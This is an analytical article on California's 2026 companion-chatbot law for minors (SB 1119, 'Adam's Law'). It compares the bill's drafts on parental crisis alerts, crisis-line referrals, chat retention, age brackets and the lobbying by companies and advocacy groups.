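California's first law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies that offer them to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. It doesn't require companies to tell parents anything. Both SB 243 and the 2026 law define a companion chatbot as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers.

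A second, stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversations. Newsom vetoed it because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, and promised to work on another bill.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI then turned to a ballot measure. They began with competing proposals and merged them in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The joint measure centred on letting parents monitor and limit children's use of AI, and would have required some alerts to parents. In March a coalition of child safety and technology groups published an open letter opposing OpenAI writing its own regulations. The advocacy group Children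 Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The sponsors put it on hold so that the legislature could address the issue.

SB 1119 builds on the measure's framework. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced it in February, and two Assembly members with a parallel bill later joined him as authors. The Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 69–4. LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) reports that it was one of 13 laws on children and technology that Newsom signed in one day.

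### Four versions of the duty to tell parents

CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, publishes every version of the bill. In each one, the clause on warning parents applied only to linked accounts. Lawmakers repeatedly changed what would trigger a warning, and they also changed how long companies should keep a child's chats.

| Version (2026) | When the company had to tell a linked parent | Deadline | What happened to the chats |
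|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Substantial risk of a "covered harm" | 24 hours | Deleted within 48 hours, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them |
| 28 April and 25 June | The same | 12 hours | The same |
| 17 August | The company knew, or should have known, of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | 12 hours | Kept for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus 10 years |
| 28 August (final) | Credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the company offers a direct route to a crisis line | As soon as practicable | No general rule, but companies must keep some records about self-harm for at least three years |

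The June version looks the broadest because it covered harms including physical injury, financial loss, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, though only if they resulted from using the chatbot. Tom first cut himself last winter, so his parents might have had no right to a warning about Saturday's message unless the chatbot had made things worse.

The 17 August version would clearly have covered him. If he wrote at 11:40 pm on Saturday, his parents would have heard by 11:40 am on Sunday. They might also have heard about Monday's essay, since a discussion of the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet* is arguably a conversation "related to suicide". A company worried about penalties would have sent many such alerts.

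The final version avoids that problem but probably doesn't cover Tom's case. He hasn't mentioned a plan, so a company could reasonably conclude that the threat isn't imminent. The company would still have to refer him to a crisis service.

Lawmakers also dropped the words "should know" from the August wording, under which a company could have broken the law if its software missed an obvious warning. The duty now begins only when the company "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat, so it will arise less often for a company with poor detection. Outsiders have already found linked ChatGPT accounts that produced no alert after explicit talk of suicide.

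### A parent or a crisis line

Once a company determines that a threat is credible and imminent, the final text, Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026, requires "at least one" of two actions.

- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the company notifies the parent, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child. It also tells the child that it is notifying the parent.
- The company gives the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, or to an equivalent service.

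Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, correctly describe notifying a parent as one of two options a company can choose. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three authors issued by Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists notice to a parent as a requirement and leaves out the other option. Parents who read only the press release could expect a warning the company doesn't have to send.

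Suppose a 15-year-old types that she has pills and will take them tonight. The company could show her a button that calls 988 and tell her linked parents nothing. The button may connect her to a trained counsellor sooner than a sleeping parent would read an email, but if she doesn't press it, nobody in the house will know about her plan. The Act separately requires a referral to a crisis service, so the second option adds only the direct connection.

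The choice does help children whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, because the company can't use the first option for them and has to provide the direct connection. For a child with a linked account, doing both is usually safer, and the Act allows it.

A company that does notify parents will have to be more open with the child than OpenAI now appears to be. It must clearly tell children with linked accounts, in advance, that a parent may hear about signs of danger. ChatGPT's assurance to a tester that it wouldn't contact parents would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

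The exception for serious harm would help Amara, the invented 14-year-old who says her father would kill her. If the company withholds the alert, it must offer her the crisis line, because the Act requires at least one of the two. But the Act doesn't explain how a company should judge whether a parent is dangerous, and it doesn't require anyone to contact another adult. It also doesn't limit what a notice may contain, so a company could send Tom's parents quotes from his chatbot messages.

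### A firmer duty after the harm

The press release is more accurate about what happens after a child has been hurt. If a company knows that a child has died or "engaged in serious self-harm based on the child user's conversations", it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can. Offering a crisis line instead is not enough in these cases. The clause doesn't mention linked accounts, so a company may have to notify a parent without one if it knows how to reach them. The clause also has no explicit exception for a dangerous parent.

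"Based on" could mean either that the company learned about the self-harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to it. Tom told the chatbot that he cut himself last winter. Under the first reading, his parents would have to be among the first to hear if the injury was serious. Under the second, the clause doesn't apply to him.

The first reading seems slightly better because the August version of the clause treated conversations as evidence, including cases where a child's messages suggested a risk of self-harm and the account then became inactive. But that reading has the strange result that a company would have to tell parents about a serious injury from last winter, yet could stay silent about a plan to self-harm tonight as long as it offered the child a crisis line.

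Families will also find the firmer duty harder to enforce. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, but not over violations of the section on notice after a death or serious self-harm. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the Act and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

### Who asked for the choice?

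The public documents don't identify who proposed letting companies choose. The Senate's summary of the Assembly's amendments mentions changes to disclosures, memory, audits, advertising and enforcement, but doesn't explain the change to parental notice. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, said only that they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders".

OpenAI was one of the companies with a stake in the result. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents the negotiations as a change in how the company approaches state regulation. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August, the day of the final amendments, that it "strongly supports" the bill, but this doesn't show that it asked for the change. OpenAI already alerts linked parents, so it had less to gain from the alternative than a company with no linked accounts.

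Trade groups had given lawmakers reasons to narrow the clause. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that companies could hardly apply the bill's definition of severe psychological harm, because children differ widely in development and resilience. In the June text, when to alert a parent depended partly on that definition. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that companies would need two crisis protocols for the same situation, one under SB 243 and another that added parental notice.

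Both complaints have some merit, but neither is a reason for a crisis line to replace a warning to parents. Lawmakers had already addressed the first on 17 August by limiting the trigger to conversations about suicide and self-harm. They could have addressed the second by putting parental notice into a single protocol. A better argument for the choice is that a parent may be asleep, unreachable or dangerous, but that would justify an exception for those cases, not a choice in every case.

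### Memory is not a log

Outside a crisis, the Act doesn't require companies to show parents anything about a child's conversations, whether transcripts, a list of topics or a usage report. The Act's definition of parental controls includes "transparency tools", but the controls it requires are for changing settings.

By default, the chatbot must not draw on earlier conversations, send push notifications, or let a child chat for more than one hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a linked parent can change these settings. A teenager who wants a third hour therefore has a reason to link accounts, which could bring alerts to families who would never have set them up. A teenager who fears a parent can stay unlinked and accept the limits, or try to pass as an adult.

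Under the Act, memory means using earlier conversations in later ones, so a company can turn it off for Ida and still keep everything she typed on its servers. It can also use earlier messages if it needs them to keep her safe, so the rule shouldn't stop software from noticing a pattern like the one in Adam Raine's conversations.

Earlier drafts would have affected the log much more, in opposite directions. Under the June version, a company would have deleted a child's chats within 48 hours unless a parent allowed memory, so parents who got an alert on Saturday would have had until Monday to ask for the conversation. The version of 17 August would have made companies keep every child's chats for a decade or more. That would have preserved evidence for families like the Raines, but it would also have left millions of harmless private conversations in storage, where thieves could steal them.

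The final rule is a reasonable compromise. After a company notifies a parent, or learns of a death or serious self-harm, it must keep for at least three years any records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. It doesn't have to keep other chats. The Act also bans selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot. The Act doesn't define a sale, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a company that transferred its chats in a bankruptcy, as Character.AI planned to do.

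A parent may still be able to get a transcript by asking. Adam's Law preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, and defines a child as anyone under 18. This creates no new right, but it suggests that Californian parents may keep some access after COPPA's right ends at 13. Adam's Law has no protected topics, so if Tom's father made a successful request because of Saturday's message, the law would not require the company to leave out Thursday's.

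### A line at 16

Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, the phone or computer will report one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A parent who sets up a child's device can make sure the bracket is right, and the child can't change it by typing a false birth date into the app. But a child who borrows a parent's laptop may still be identified as an adult.

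When a child opens a chatbot in a web browser, the company may receive no such report. It must then reasonably determine whether the user is a minor. Under rules proposed by the state's attorney general, the company could rely on an age estimate from a photo of the user's face or on an official ID, but not on the user's own statement of their age.

The brackets make little difference to what parents can see or do.

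| | Under 13 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis notice to a linked parent | One of the company's two options | The same | The same |
| Parent can change time limits and notifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent can switch off access altogether | Yes | Yes | Company need not offer this |
| Chatbot's memory of earlier chats | Off unless a parent turns it on | The same | Company may turn it on if it has strong safeguards |

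Nothing in the table changes at 13, the cutoff that COPPA and most chatbots use. Parents lose the guaranteed off switch when their child turns 16, which respects an older teenager's independence without hiding a crisis from anyone. A company could still offer the switch to parents of 17-year-olds.

The memory rule may unintentionally leave older teenagers with less privacy from their parents than younger ones, when if anything they should have more. For users aged 16 and over, a company can save old conversations for the teenager to continue, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The Act gives no such permission for younger children, so a cautious company might not let a 14-year-old reopen last week's chat. A parent could then find less to read on a 14-year-old's phone than on a 16-year-old's.

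### Objections from companies, privacy groups and child advocates

In the *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups welcomed the bill's general approach, including parental controls and the state's existing age brackets, but objected to its overlap with SB 243. Lawmakers removed much of the overlap by repealing SB 243's separate rules for minors, though they kept its general crisis protocol.

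TechNet also argued that fixed time limits might suit a companion app but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. A parent with a linked account can lift the limits, so the objection is weak for most families, but it is stronger for a teenager whose parents won't link an account or can't safely be asked. She could reach the two-hour limit halfway through an essay and have no adult who can lift it.

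Companies also objected to the cost of independent audits. The final Act delays the first audits until 2029 and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. So for at least the first 18 months, no outside auditor has to check how a company's crisis protocol works. The company must publish a high-level description of the protocol, but the description could be too general for parents to learn what triggers an alert.

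Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted to extend the protections to adults and to hold audits every two years instead of every year. Lawmakers adopted the two-year cycle. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records no objection from any group that an alert could expose a teenager's sexuality or reach an abusive parent. The final text partly addresses the danger of alerting an abusive parent, but not the danger of exposing a teenager's sexuality.

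In *AB 2023*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the parallel bill, the Children's Advocacy Institute argues that the bill doesn't do enough to protect children. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with a child. The final Act instead requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Lawmakers removed a ban on chatbots expressing emotional attachment in the last round of amendments.

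Two of the remaining rules could do more for parents than the notice clause. Companies must take reasonable measures to ensure that a chatbot doesn't discourage a child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern, or encourage the child to hide their chatbot use. A parent may then hear about a problem before it becomes an imminent threat.

### New York, Colorado and Congress

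New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill that draws more on the language of AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted California to borrow from New York's bill. According to the committee, aligning the two bills would give California a clearer ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship. Such a ban is meant to make the chatbot safer whether or not a parent is watching.

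Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any conversational AI service open to the public. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states' laws. An age estimate alone can't trigger an alert to a parent, as with OpenAI's age prediction.

COPPA 2.0, a bill in Congress, would as introduced give rights over data to teenagers rather than their parents. Adam's Law protects parents' requests for a child's data "except as limited by federal law", so if the bill became law, companies might have to refuse a request from a 15-year-old's father that California law would otherwise allow.
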